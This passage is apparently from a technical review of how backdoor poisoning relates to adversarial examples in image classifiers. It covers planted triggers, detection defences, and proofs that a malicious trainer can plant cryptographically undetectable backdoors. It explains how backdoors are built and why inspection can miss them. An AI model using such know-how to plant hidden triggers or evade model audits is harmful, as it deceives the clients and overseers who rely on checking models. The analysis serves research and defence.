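*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the same phenomena by how networks store features. A layer with $n$ units can represent more than $n$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, it changes the reading of feature $j$ by $a_i \langle v_i, v_j \rangle$. This interference is usually small, and a network can suppress it with a negative bias.

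An adversary can make many small interferences between features add up. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. Activating one of them by 0.2 changes the reading of the target feature by only 0.01, but activating all of them by 0.2 each changes it by 1. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. They were reluctant to say how much this contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

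Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them, and varied how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they measured superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 autoencoder features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. They had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

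*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) interprets the relabelling experiment differently from Ilyas and colleagues. On this account, an adversarial change towards "cat" activates a mixture of features that interfere with the network's genuine way of recognising cats, and a new network can learn from that mixture. The paper leaves open whether networks only suppress interference or also use it.

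Training on the poison can connect the trigger directly to the target class, so a backdoor does not need interference. Superposition may still explain how a network with no spare capacity can represent the trigger. Rarely active features cause the least interference when stored in overlapping directions, and the feature for a trigger that never occurs in clean data would be inactive on all clean inputs.

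### The trigger as a planted feature

The definition of a useful feature refers only to the distribution of the data, and a poisoner changes that distribution. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if an input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose that triggered examples make up a share $\rho$ of the training set and all have label $+1$, while the other examples divide evenly between the two classes. After scaling $\phi$ to mean 0 and variance 1, its correlation with the label is

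$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, g(x)\big] = \sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The correlation between the trigger and the target class is about 0.1 with 1% poison and 0.009 with one poisoned image in 12,000. It is low because most images do not have the trigger, even though every image that does is labeled as the target class. The probability of the target class given the trigger, $\Pr(y = t \mid \phi(x) = 1)$, is therefore a better measure of what the network can learn from the poison.

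Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, suggest viewing triggers as a special case of non-robust features, because an adversary who can add or remove a trigger can also reverse its correlation with the label. This description fits the poisoned data but usually not the clean data, since a patch predicts the label only as a result of the poisoning. If Ilyas and colleagues had given each new label its own corner patch instead of an adversarial change, a network could have learned the patches and still done no better than chance on clean test images.

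Karayalçin and colleagues also looked for the planted feature inside poisoned networks. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and pass information between them. For each network they computed the backdoor direction, which is the average difference in a layer's activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images. They then removed this direction $\hat r$, a vector of length 1, from each weight matrix $W$ that could write it into the network's running representation:

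$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W.$$

Across 33 networks with effective backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy slipped only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The share of triggered images that the networks labelled correctly rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. The main exception was a blended-image trigger on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset. In the opposite test, adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the networks predict the target class 93.7% of the time.

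The attacks included patches, blended images, WaNet's warping, and input-dependent patterns, so a trigger whose pixels vary from image to image can still act through a single internal direction. This evidence does not cover edge-case triggers, because the method compares each triggered image with a clean version of itself, and a photograph of a Southwest plane has no clean version.

### Why poison can look like ordinary data

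If a trigger is just another feature, a defender may be unable to distinguish it from the natural ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, illustrates this by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely. After the network was trained on these images, adding a hat to a picture of something else shifted its predictions towards "cat". The poisoned images were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so a defender could not call them an attack without assuming something about how often cats should wear hats. Similar triggers also exist without poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

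Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, and describe how attackers can violate the common ones. Some defences rely on poisoned and clean images forming separate groups in a network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. Others rely on the trigger being small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Clean-label poison can defeat defences that rely on poisoned examples not helping the network classify clean ones. Other defences ignore features rare enough for an attacker to have planted, but many features that a network needs are equally rare.

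Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature $\phi$, let $G_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples that have it, after training on a set that contains exactly $k$ other examples with the feature. The margin is the score of an example's assigned label minus the highest score of any other label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example,

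$$G_\phi(k+1) - G_\phi(k).$$

Images of a rare dog breed have high strength because each new one noticeably improves recognition of the breed, while images with grass or sky have low strength.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured the strength of a trigger by putting a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, giving those images the same label, and training 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The margin on triggered images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the half, while the margin on clean images did not change. The networks had therefore learned a rule that grew stronger with each poisoned example but did not affect other inputs, as both the reliability view and the low-density argument require.

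They justify the assumption by the success of the attack. A backdoor that fails without poison and works with $p$ poisoned examples must become much stronger somewhere between 0 and $p$. But a defender has to measure its strength at a particular number of poisoned examples, and the increase may happen at a different number. They ran into this problem in one of eight experimental settings. With 5% poison, half the training set already contained enough poisoned images for the backdoor to work fully, so adding more barely strengthened it. A randomly chosen poisoned image then ranked above a randomly chosen clean one in only 60.9% of cases. Using 30% of the data instead of half raised this figure to 99.3%. In the other seven settings, it was at least 97.0% without this change.

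That check relied on knowing which images were poisoned. The actual defence instead searches for groups of training images that strongly support one another's labels. The researchers deleted the most suspicious tenth of the data (a fifth in one setting) and retrained the model. Accuracy on triggered images was then between 83% and 85% in every setting, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

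A feature's strength is useful for detecting backdoors, but it doesn't explain well why triggers work. Strength measures how quickly examples with the feature change the network's output, so calling a trigger strong largely restates that the attack works. An explanation has to identify what makes some features stronger than others.

### Positive, neutral and negative triggers

A trigger may work because a network trained on clean data already associates it with the target class. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, classify triggers by their effect on such a network. A positive trigger moves the network's prediction towards the target class, a negative trigger moves it away, and a neutral trigger has almost no effect. They consider most known backdoor triggers neutral, including the BadNets patch.

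To compare the triggers, the researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with each one and labeled the poisoned images as one target class. They used PGD to compute the positive and negative triggers separately for each image on another clean network. Marksman, an earlier attack, uses a second network to compute its triggers.

| Trigger | Attack success, clean network | Attack success, poisoned network |
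|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74.82% | 99.91% |
| Neutral, BadNets patch | 0.52% | 99.87% |
| Neutral, Marksman | 0.63% | 32.77% |
| Negative | 0.00% | 0.01% |

A trigger needs no natural connection with its target class, since almost all of the patch's success came from the poison. The positive trigger, by contrast, was already an effective targeted adversarial example against the clean network, and the poison strengthened that response. Huang and colleagues made their poisoned images the way Ilyas and colleagues made their relabelled ones, by altering an image towards class $t$ and labelling it $t$. The main difference is that Huang and colleagues did this to 1% of the training set instead of all of it.

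Positive triggers' head start made little difference with a single target class, but it mattered more when the network had to learn a different trigger for every class. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes and a 1% poisoning rate, positive triggers succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 24% for patches that differed from class to class.

The negative trigger is a problem for a simple version of either view. Images with adversarial noise are rare in clean data, and in the poisoned data this noise always came with the target class. Yet the network did not learn to associate the noise with that class. A likely reason is that the noise amplifies features that indicate other classes, and those features appear with their usual labels in tens of thousands of clean images. The noise also differed from image to image, so there was no fixed pattern to learn instead. If so, the inputs had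 rare pixel patterns, but the features that the network used were not rare.

### Combining rarity and reliability

Rarity removes contrary evidence, and reliability gives the network something to learn. Counting examples makes the relation between them exact. Suppose that $n$ poisoned examples carry the trigger and have the target label. Among the correctly labelled examples that also carry it, let $c_t$ belong to the target class and $c_o$ to other classes. The reliability of the trigger is then

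$$r = \frac{n + c_t}{n + c_t + c_o}.$$

If the trigger is rare in correctly labelled data, both $c_t$ and $c_o$ are small and $r$ is close to 1. When $c_t = 0$, $r$ is the share of examples with the trigger that are poisoned. This is $s(x)$ from the low-density argument, measured over a feature instead of around a point. The two views therefore make the same prediction for many attacks that use wrong labels.

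A corner patch on MNIST digits meets both conditions easily. Here $c_t = c_o = 0$, so $r = 1$ however few images the attacker poisons. What the network learns from one poisoned digit also applies to other poisoned digits.

For the Southwest planes $r = 1$ as well, and the airline's colours are a plausible common feature that separates them from other aeroplanes. The definition of edge cases doesn't require a common feature. A collection of unrelated oddities, such as one blurred frog, one purple horse and one ship seen from below, can satisfy the same limit on probability. A network might memorise the attacker's label for each of them, but the reliability view predicts that it would not apply the label to new oddities, because they have nothing in common for it to detect. If rarity alone explained why triggers work, there would be no reason to expect the oddities to behave differently from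 the planes.

A common object fails as a trigger because many clean images show it with other labels. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images and ten equally common classes, and 5% of the images show a pair of glasses, regardless of class. Then $c_t = 250$ and $c_o = 2{,}250$. Adding 500 poisoned images with glasses raises the reliability from 10% to 25%. The attacker would need 2,000 poisoned images to reach 50%, and 20,000 to reach 90%. If only 0.1% of the clean images showed glasses, 500 poisoned images would raise the reliability to 92%.

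The two views can disagree when the trigger also appears in correctly labelled data, depending on the class of those examples.

| Correctly labelled examples that carry the trigger | Prediction if only rarity matters | Prediction if reliability matters |
|---|---|---|
| From other classes | Weaker backdoor | Weaker backdoor |
| From the target class | Weaker backdoor | Equally strong or stronger backdoor |

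In *Attack of the Tails*, the honest clients who held correctly labeled images of Southwest planes weakened the backdoor. This case belongs in the first row, so it fits both views.

Natural features of the target class are a better test of the rarity view. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a finding that adding deer antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Antlers are common among deer, so a trigger does not have to be rare in the data as a whole. But the clean data has no frogs with antlers labeled "frog" from which the network could learn that antlers don't make a frog a deer. In the formula, $c_t$ is large but $c_o$ is close to zero. The rarity view is therefore right only about the lack of counterexamples.

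Reliability is not sufficient either. A clean-label trigger predicts the target class perfectly, because only training images of that class carry it. But Huang and colleagues found that clean-label patches with a different design for each class succeeded only 10.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, even with 10% poison. With wrong labels and 1% poison, the same kind of patch succeeded much more often (the paper gives figures of both 84% and 95%).

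The loss function explains much of this difference. With the standard cross-entropy loss, a training example pushes up the score of its assigned label in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. For a frog with a patch and the label "truck", the network might start with $p = 0.01$, so the push is 0.99. For a truck with the same patch, $p$ might already be 0.99 because of the wheels and outline, so the push is only 0.01. The patch is equally reliable in both cases, but learning it lowers the loss much more when no other feature predicts the assigned label.

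This is why some clean-label attackers first distort the images they poison. In the eight settings tested by Khaddaj and colleagues, a network trained with 5% clean-label poison and otherwise unaltered images still classified 71.7% of triggered test images correctly. That figure fell to 41.9% when the attacker first distorted the poisoned images with adversarial changes. Positive triggers help in another way, by adding evidence for the target class that a clean network already recognises. In the clean-label setting where patches succeeded 10.8% of the time, positive triggers succeeded 92.2% of the time.

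## What has been proved about the link

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues prove that if an unpoisoned network has adversarial examples, then under certain conditions a small change to its weights is enough to plant a backdoor. The proof converts an input change that causes a wrong output into a weight change with the same effect.

### From an input change to a weight change

The proof covers fully connected networks in which each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and then replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU). The norm of a matrix, written $\|W\|$, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The theorem requires every weight matrix to have a norm of at most 1.

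Let $D$ be the clean examples and $D_{\text{edge}}$ the edge cases, each with the label that the attacker wants. Suppose that every input $x$ in $D_{\text{edge}}$ has an adversarial change $\delta(x)$, shorter than $\varepsilon$, that makes the network output the attacker's label. The attacker picks one layer, with weight matrix $W$, and looks for a replacement $W'$ that gives the same label without any change to the input. Let $a(x)$ be the vector that reaches this layer when the network's input is $x$. Two conditions are enough:

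$$W'a(x) = W a(x) \ \text{ for } x \in D, \qquad W'a(x) = W a\big(x+\delta(x)\big) \ \text{ for } x \in D_{\text{edge}}.$$

The later layers stay the same, so the first condition preserves the network's output on every clean example. Under the second condition, the modified layer produces the same output for an unaltered edge case as the original layer did for its adversarial version, so the rest of the network gives the edge case the attacker's label.

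Now let $\Delta = W' - W$ be the change to the weights, and let $e(x) = a(x+\delta(x)) - a(x)$ be the effect of the adversarial change on the vector that reaches the layer. The conditions become $\Delta a(x) = 0$ for clean examples and $\Delta a(x) = W e(x)$ for edge cases. To write them as one equation, let $A$ be the matrix with one row $a(x)$ for each example in $D$ and $D_{\text{edge}}$. Let $E$ be the matrix with one column per example, equal to $e(x)$ for an edge case and to zero for a clean example. Then

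$$\Delta A^{\top} = W E, \qquad\text{with smallest solution}\qquad \Delta = W E\,(A A^{\top})^{-1} A.$$

The solution exists if $AA^\top$ is invertible, which means that no row of $A$ is a combination of the others. Its norm is at most the product of the norms of its three factors. The norm of $W$ is at most 1. No earlier layer lengthens a difference between two vectors, so each $e(x)$ is shorter than $\varepsilon$, and the norm of $E$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$. The remaining factor has norm $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $A$, a number close to zero when some row is nearly a combination of the others. The result is the upper bound in the theorem:

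$$\|W' - W\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}.$$

Wang and colleagues used 196 training photographs of Southwest planes, each in four rotations, which makes 784 edge cases. The square root of 784 is 28, so the bound is $28\varepsilon/\rho$.

Keeping the change $\Delta$ small limits the damage to clean inputs outside $D$, because the layer's output on such an input $x$ moves by at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|a(x)\|$. It also helps an attacker in federated learning who sends the server altered weights instead of training on poisoned data, because the server may scale down any client's update whose norm exceeds a set limit.

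### Why rare triggers need smaller changes

The same two conditions also give a lower bound. Take an edge case $x$ and a clean example $x'$. Subtracting $\Delta a(x') = 0$ from $\Delta a(x) = We(x)$ leaves $\Delta\big(a(x) - a(x')\big) = We(x)$, and therefore

$$\|W' - W\| \ge \frac{\|W e(x)\|}{\|a(x) - a(x')\|}.$$

The layer's output has to change for $x$ but stay the same for $x'$. If the two produce nearly the same vector, this requires a large weight change. Suppose the adversarial change moves the layer's output by 0.5. If the nearest clean vector is at a distance of 5, the bound is 0.1. If the distance is 0.05, the bound is 10, which is ten times the norm that the theorem allows for the original weights.

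Wang and colleagues take this result as a reason to use edge cases, and it agrees with the low-density argument. In the two-coordinate example, it gives the same limit on the weight as before, so the weight has to grow as the trigger gets smaller. A trigger no larger than the typical noise would need a weight so large that the classifier would also mislabel many clean inputs.

The theorem as printed has $\|W a(x+\delta(x))\|$ in the numerator of the lower bound, instead of $\|We(x)\|$. That cannot be right in general, because the printed quantity does not shrink as the adversarial change shrinks, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the lower bound would exceed the upper bound. The full proof in the preprint leads to the version given here.

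In this bound, closeness means closeness between the vectors at one layer, which can differ from closeness in pixels. A Southwest plane may have very different colours from other aeroplanes and still produce a similar vector near the end of the network, where the features that distinguish aeroplanes from trucks matter most. A change to the last layer would then have to be large, while a change to an earlier layer, where the colours still make a difference, could be smaller. The bound covers changes to a single layer, so it does not apply to ordinary training, which changes all layers at once.

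### What the theorem establishes

In the theorem, a backdoor exists if some weights $W'$ give the wanted label to every example in $D$ and $D_{\text{edge}}$. The proof does not imply that training on poisoned data would find those weights. A network trained on Huang and colleagues' negative triggers, for example, did not learn the intended rule.

The definition also covers only the listed examples. A network that memorises the attacker's label for 784 photographs meets the definition, even if it labels every other Southwest plane correctly. Attack success rates, by contrast, are measured on triggered inputs absent from the training data.

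The condition on $AA^\top$ is hard to meet. The rows of $A$ can be independent only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the last layer of the network that Wang and colleagues trained on it has 512 inputs, so at most 512 of the more than 50,000 rows can be independent. A reviewer of their paper raised this problem, noting that the activations of real networks tend to be highly correlated, which would make the upper bound vacuous.

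Even where the condition holds, the bound can be too large to be useful because $\rho$ can be very small. The value of $\rho$ is at most the distance between the closest two rows of $A$ divided by $\sqrt 2$, so two nearly identical clean photographs raise the bound even though they have nothing to do with the attack.

A more basic problem is that the adversarial examples are unnecessary if $AA^\top$ is invertible. The equation $\Delta A^\top = B$ then has a solution for every matrix $B$, so the attacker can give the edge cases any outputs that this layer's weights can produce. A perfectly robust network of the same width would have a backdoor too. Adversarial examples affect only the bound on how large a weight change the attacker needs, which is smaller when the adversarial perturbations are smaller.

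Wang and colleagues' theorem supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. If a defender could prove that no weight change of norm $r$ or less plants the backdoor, then at least one edge case would have no adversarial change shorter than $r\rho/\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$. Most defences against backdoors do not try to prove anything like this. A defender who finds and deletes the poisoned images has stopped the attack, but the trained network may still have as many adversarial examples as before.

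The condition is also stronger than an attacker needs. Clean examples do not have to be independent of one another, because $\Delta$ maps all of them to zero. Each edge case only has to add a new direction outside the span of the clean vectors. Manoj and Blum's result on linear classifiers uses this kind of spare dimension. The layer's output on clean examples also does not have to stay exactly the same. The two-coordinate classifier has only two inputs, so with thousands of training examples $AA^\top$ is not invertible. Its backdoor still works because small changes to clean scores do not change the labels.

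A pattern trigger can work with a single spare direction, however many images it has to cover. Take a fully connected digit classifier and a corner pixel that is dark in every clean image. The first-layer weights for this pixel form one column of the matrix $W$, and they always multiply zero on clean digits. Now suppose that the network has a universal perturbation $v$. The attacker replaces the pixel's column with the vector $Wv$. Clean digits produce the same outputs as before. When the corner pixel is lit, with value 1, the first layer computes

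$$Wx + Wv = W(x+v),$$

so the network gives the digit the label that it previously gave to $x+v$. One altered column has turned a universal perturbation, whose form the attacker could not choose, into a trigger of the attacker's choice. Here, too, adversarial weakness is convenient but not essential. The column could hold any other vector that pushes the later layers towards the target class, and $Wv$ is simply one that is guaranteed to be short if $v$ is.

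### The converse

A network with a backdoor need not have had adversarial examples before the attack, and Wang and colleagues do not prove otherwise. In the two-coordinate example, an adversary has to change $x_1$ by about 1, half the distance between the classes, to alter the clean classifier's label. This classifier is about as robust as the data allow, yet an attacker can plant a backdoor with a trigger of length 0.1. Once poisoning has given $x_2$ a weight of 20, a change of about 0.05 is enough to alter the label, so the backdoor has created adversarial examples that the clean classifier did not have.

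A limited converse holds for small weight changes in the first layer. Suppose the altered weights $W + \Delta$ give an input $x$ the attacker's label, and the rows of $W$ are linearly independent. Then some change $u$ to the input satisfies $Wu = \Delta x$. On the changed input, the original first layer computes $W(x+u) = Wx + \Delta x$, which is what the altered layer computes on $x$, so the original network outputs the attacker's label too. The shortest such $u$ has length at most $\|\Delta\|\,\|x\|$ divided by the smallest singular value of $W$. If the weight change is small and this singular value is not, the original network had an adversarial example close to $x$.

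The weight change in the two-coordinate example is large. It adds 20 to the weight on $x_2$, which raises the score of a triggered input by 2. An adversary could get the same rise from the clean classifier only by adding 2 to $x_1$, which moves the input all the way from one class to the other. Whether a backdoor corresponds to an adversarial weakness the clean model already had therefore depends on how much the attacker changed the model.

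### Changing inputs and weights together

Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) treat the two kinds of change as parts of one attack in *A Tale of Evil Twins*. Their attacker starts from an input and a trained model and adjusts both, to minimise a sum of the form

$$L(\theta, x, t) + \lambda\,F(x) + \nu\,S(\theta).$$

The first term is the loss on the target class $t$. The term $F$ grows as the input moves away from the original, and $S$ grows as the model's behaviour on other inputs changes. The weights $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set how heavily the objective penalizes each kind of damage. The attack alternates between improving the input for the current model and improving the model for the current input.

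"A Tale of Evil Twins: Adversarial Inputs versus Poisoned Models" reports, from both analysis and experiments, that changes to the input and changes to the model reinforce each other. An attacker who accepts a little damage to the input can do much less damage to the model, and vice versa. The paper also finds that optimising the trigger and the model together makes a backdoor attack harder for several detection methods to detect.

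The score $x_1 + w x_2$ shows how such reinforcement can arise. If $w$ and $x_2$ both start at zero, raising either one alone leaves the score unchanged because their product is still zero, but raising both adds $w x_2$. Doubling $w$ halves the change in $x_2$ that a typical input needs to reach the boundary, but also causes more errors on clean inputs.

An adversarial example changes only the input, an edge-case backdoor changes only the model, and a pattern backdoor changes both, so it lies between them on this scale. The scale describes how much an attacker has to change the input and the model to get a wrong label. It doesn't explain why such small input changes can mislead a network trained on clean data, so it can't show whether that weakness has the same origin as a backdoor.

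### How hard it is to check a model

*Attack of the Tails* also contains two propositions about finding a backdoor. In the first, a defender knows the correct output $g(x)$ for every input and wants to check whether a ReLU network $f$ agrees with $g$ everywhere on the cube $[0,1]^n$, where each of the $n$ input coordinates lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve many problems that have no known efficient method.

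They do this by translating a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of $m$ clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. In the network, an input coordinate of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A few ReLU units compute a value $c_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each clause, which equals 1 when the clause is satisfied. The output is

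$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x) - m + 1\Big).$$

If a choice of values satisfies every clause, the sum is $m$ and the output is 1; otherwise the output is 0. Inputs between 0 and 1 do not help, because rounding each coordinate to the nearer end never lowers the output. Let $g$ be zero everywhere. Then $f$ differs from $g$ at some point exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and the solution acts as the trigger.

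Wang and colleagues note that the result may already be known and that the idea of encoding logic in a ReLU network is not new. The result is about the worst case. Some networks are as hard to check as the hardest logic puzzles, but a network poisoned with pictures of planes need not be one of them. The problem is also stricter than the one a defender faces, because any disagreement between $f$ and $g$ counts as a backdoor, even an ordinary mistake on a single blurred photograph. Nearly every real classifier would therefore fail the check.

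The second proposition is about defenders who search with gradients. Wang and colleagues want two functions that agree, gradients included, everywhere except in a tiny region. A search that starts outside this region then gets no hint of where the difference lies. With $\bar x$ for the average of an input's coordinates, they use

$$f(x) = \max(\bar x - 1,\, 0), \qquad g(x) = \max\big(\bar x - \tfrac12,\, 0\big).$$

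An average of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so $f$ is zero on the whole cube. The function $g$ is positive where the coordinates sum to more than $n/2$. The preprint's proof bounds this region's share of the cube by $e^{-n/2}$.

That step is wrong. If each coordinate is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, their average is above one half as often as below it, so the region fills half the cube. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average exceeds its expected value by some margin, but here the margin is zero. A higher threshold repairs the argument. If $g(x) = \max(\bar x - \tfrac34, 0)$, the margin is $\tfrac14$, and the inequality gives

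$$\Pr\Big(\sum_i x_i \ge \tfrac{3n}{4}\Big) \le e^{-2n(1/4)^2} = e^{-n/8}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so this bound is below $10^{-166}$. But the two functions differ at the corner where every coordinate is 1, because $g$ equals $\tfrac14$ there. The proposition therefore still holds, but with a different constant.

Still, this result has limited relevance to real models. It assumes uniformly distributed data, and another reviewer asked how strong that assumption is. For images it is very strong, because a random point in the cube looks like static and all natural photographs together fill a negligible part of it. A region can therefore be tiny under this distribution whether the photographs in it are rare or common. Anyone who reads the two weights and thresholds can also easily tell where the functions differ, and so find the hidden region. And the functions are completely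 flat outside the region, whereas the loss of a trained network usually has a gradient that a search can follow.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives much stronger results. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as a bank that orders a model for loan decisions. The trainer delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret that lets its holder get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

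They describe such a backdoor with two procedures. The first trains a classifier $\tilde h$, with outputs $-1$ and $+1$, and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

In this setting, every input $x$ has a backdoored version $x'$, which is by definition an adversarial example if the classifier was right about $x$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde h$ from a classifier that an honest trainer would have produced.

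Goldwasser and colleagues construct one backdoor for the case where the client can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify with a public key. The delivered model behaves like the original unless an input carries a valid signature in its fine details. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. Someone who has seen several backdoored inputs still can't make a new one. The backdoor can be added to any classifier without the training data, and it survives further training by gradient descent. But a client who can inspect the model's internal workings might notice the part that checks signatures.

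The other constructions hide the backdoor even from a client who has the weights and the training data. They apply to methods that first draw random features and then fit a simple classifier to them. The trainer uses the agreed data and follows the agreed algorithm, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. These numbers have a hidden regularity along a secret direction, and shifting an input slightly in that direction reverses the classifier's output. Detecting the regularity would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with random frequencies, the problem is about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, it is the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

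None of these constructions uses poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors made by poisoning would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defences can often find statistical traces of poisoning in a network's activations. The undetectable backdoors are therefore better evidence of what a malicious trainer can achieve than of what happens when a network learns from poisoned data to label images with a yellow square as trucks.

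The proofs confirm one part of the rarity view under very general assumptions. If inputs that activate the backdoor made up a share $q$ of clean data, a client could expect to find one in about $1/q$ ordinary test examples and notice the wrong answer. An efficient client can run any number of tests that grows as a power of the problem's size. For the backdoor to stay hidden, $q$ must therefore be smaller than the inverse of every such number, which means backdoored inputs must almost never appear in clean data.

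Undetectable backdoors also limit efficient tests of adversarial robustness. If a training method always produces a classifier $h$ with no adversarial examples, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor for this method, then the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ has an adversarial example for every input, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from $h$. Any efficient robustness test must therefore give the same result for both classifiers, so it is wrong about one of them.

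The guarantee covers PGD because PGD is an efficient algorithm. If PGD found adversarial examples for $\tilde h$, a client could use it to tell the two classifiers apart, which the guarantee rules out. Under PGD, $\tilde h$ would therefore appear as robust as a truly robust model. Mądry and colleagues' experiments could not rule out adversarial examples that gradient searches miss, and $\tilde h$ has many of them.

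Only someone with the key can find these hidden adversarial examples, whereas PGD finds ordinary ones on a normally trained network within a few steps and without any secret. Goldwasser and colleagues also point to earlier proofs that adversarial examples can follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where a random point is likely to lie close to the boundary of any classifier that does not give nearly all points the same label. Those proofs involve no attacker at training time, so planting is only one possible source of adversarial examples.

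The guarantee does not cover every defence. A client could supply the random numbers for training, or demand proof that the trainer drew them honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a method that adds random noise to each input before classification, so that a slight alteration no longer determines the output. For this method to work, the client must know how large the backdoor's alterations can be. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design the backdoor to use larger alterations, and adding enough noise to block those may ruin the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

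*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* extends the idea from random features and networks with one hidden layer to a large class of deep feedforward networks. The tampered networks are close to honest ones in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Even a test with unlimited computing power would therefore have little chance of telling them apart if it saw only the weights. With a secret key, the attacker can find inputs that are far apart but produce unusually similar outputs. These are an unusual type of adversarial example, since an ordinary one makes a small change to the input that greatly alters the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such inputs without the key.

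### Watermarks, attacks and defences

Some owners plant backdoors in their own models so they can prove that a copy is stolen. Such a backdoor is called a watermark. The owner keeps a set of inputs that the model answers in an unusual way, and a suspected copy that gives the same answers probably came from the original. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Turan and colleagues (2024) study when watermarking is possible and how it relates to defending a model against adversarial inputs.

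They treat both as games between two players with limited computing power. In the watermark game, the owner publishes a model and then sends the other player inputs that look like ordinary data. The watermark works if a player who relies on the published model gets many of these inputs wrong, even after trying to remove the watermark, while a player who trained a model independently could get them right. In the defence game, the defender publishes the model and an attacker sends the inputs. The defence works if the defender answers correctly or recognises the inputs as suspicious.

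Their main theorem is that almost every classification task allows a watermark, a defence, or both. The exceptions are tasks with what they call a transferable attack, an efficient way to produce inputs that look like ordinary data and fool every efficient defender. Unlike a watermark, which is tied to one published model, a transferable attack works whatever model the defender has trained.

Głuch and colleagues show that the exceptions exist. They use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, to construct a task with a transferable attack. They also show that any task with such an attack can serve as a building block for cryptography, so it has to be computationally complex. There is always a defence for tasks that a collection of classifiers with bounded VC dimension can solve, and some of these tasks also have a watermark.

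This link differs in kind from the one in *Attack of the Tails*, which converts one network's adversarial examples into a backdoor. Głuch and colleagues compare what is possible across whole tasks, and a task may allow both a watermark and a defence. The inputs in their result must look like ordinary data as a group, but they need not be small alterations of particular images. These inputs are therefore closer to edge cases than to patches, since a patch that never occurs in clean data would be detected at once.

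## The case that backdoors and adversarial examples have different causes

The proofs convert one attack into the other under particular conditions, so they do not establish whether backdoors and adversarial examples arise in the same way in practice. There is a simple argument that they do not. If two networks with the same architecture are trained on the same clean images, but one is also trained on a few hundred poisoned images, both will have adversarial examples but only the poisoned one will have the backdoor.

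The results of Huang and colleagues fit this argument, because the BadNets patch almost never worked on a network trained without the poison. The two-coordinate classifier had no adversarial examples before it acquired a backdoor.

The survey *Backdoor Learning*, by Li and colleagues, says that backdoor and adversarial attacks are essentially different, both in what the attacker can access and in why they work. It attributes adversarial examples to differences between how models and people behave, and backdoors to the "excessive learning ability" of neural networks, which lets an attacker connect a trigger with a label.

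The survey reports no experiment supporting this last distinction, and the two descriptions overlap. A backdoored network that classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign also behaves differently from a person. An unpoisoned network that relies on non-robust features has also learned more from its photographs than a person would.

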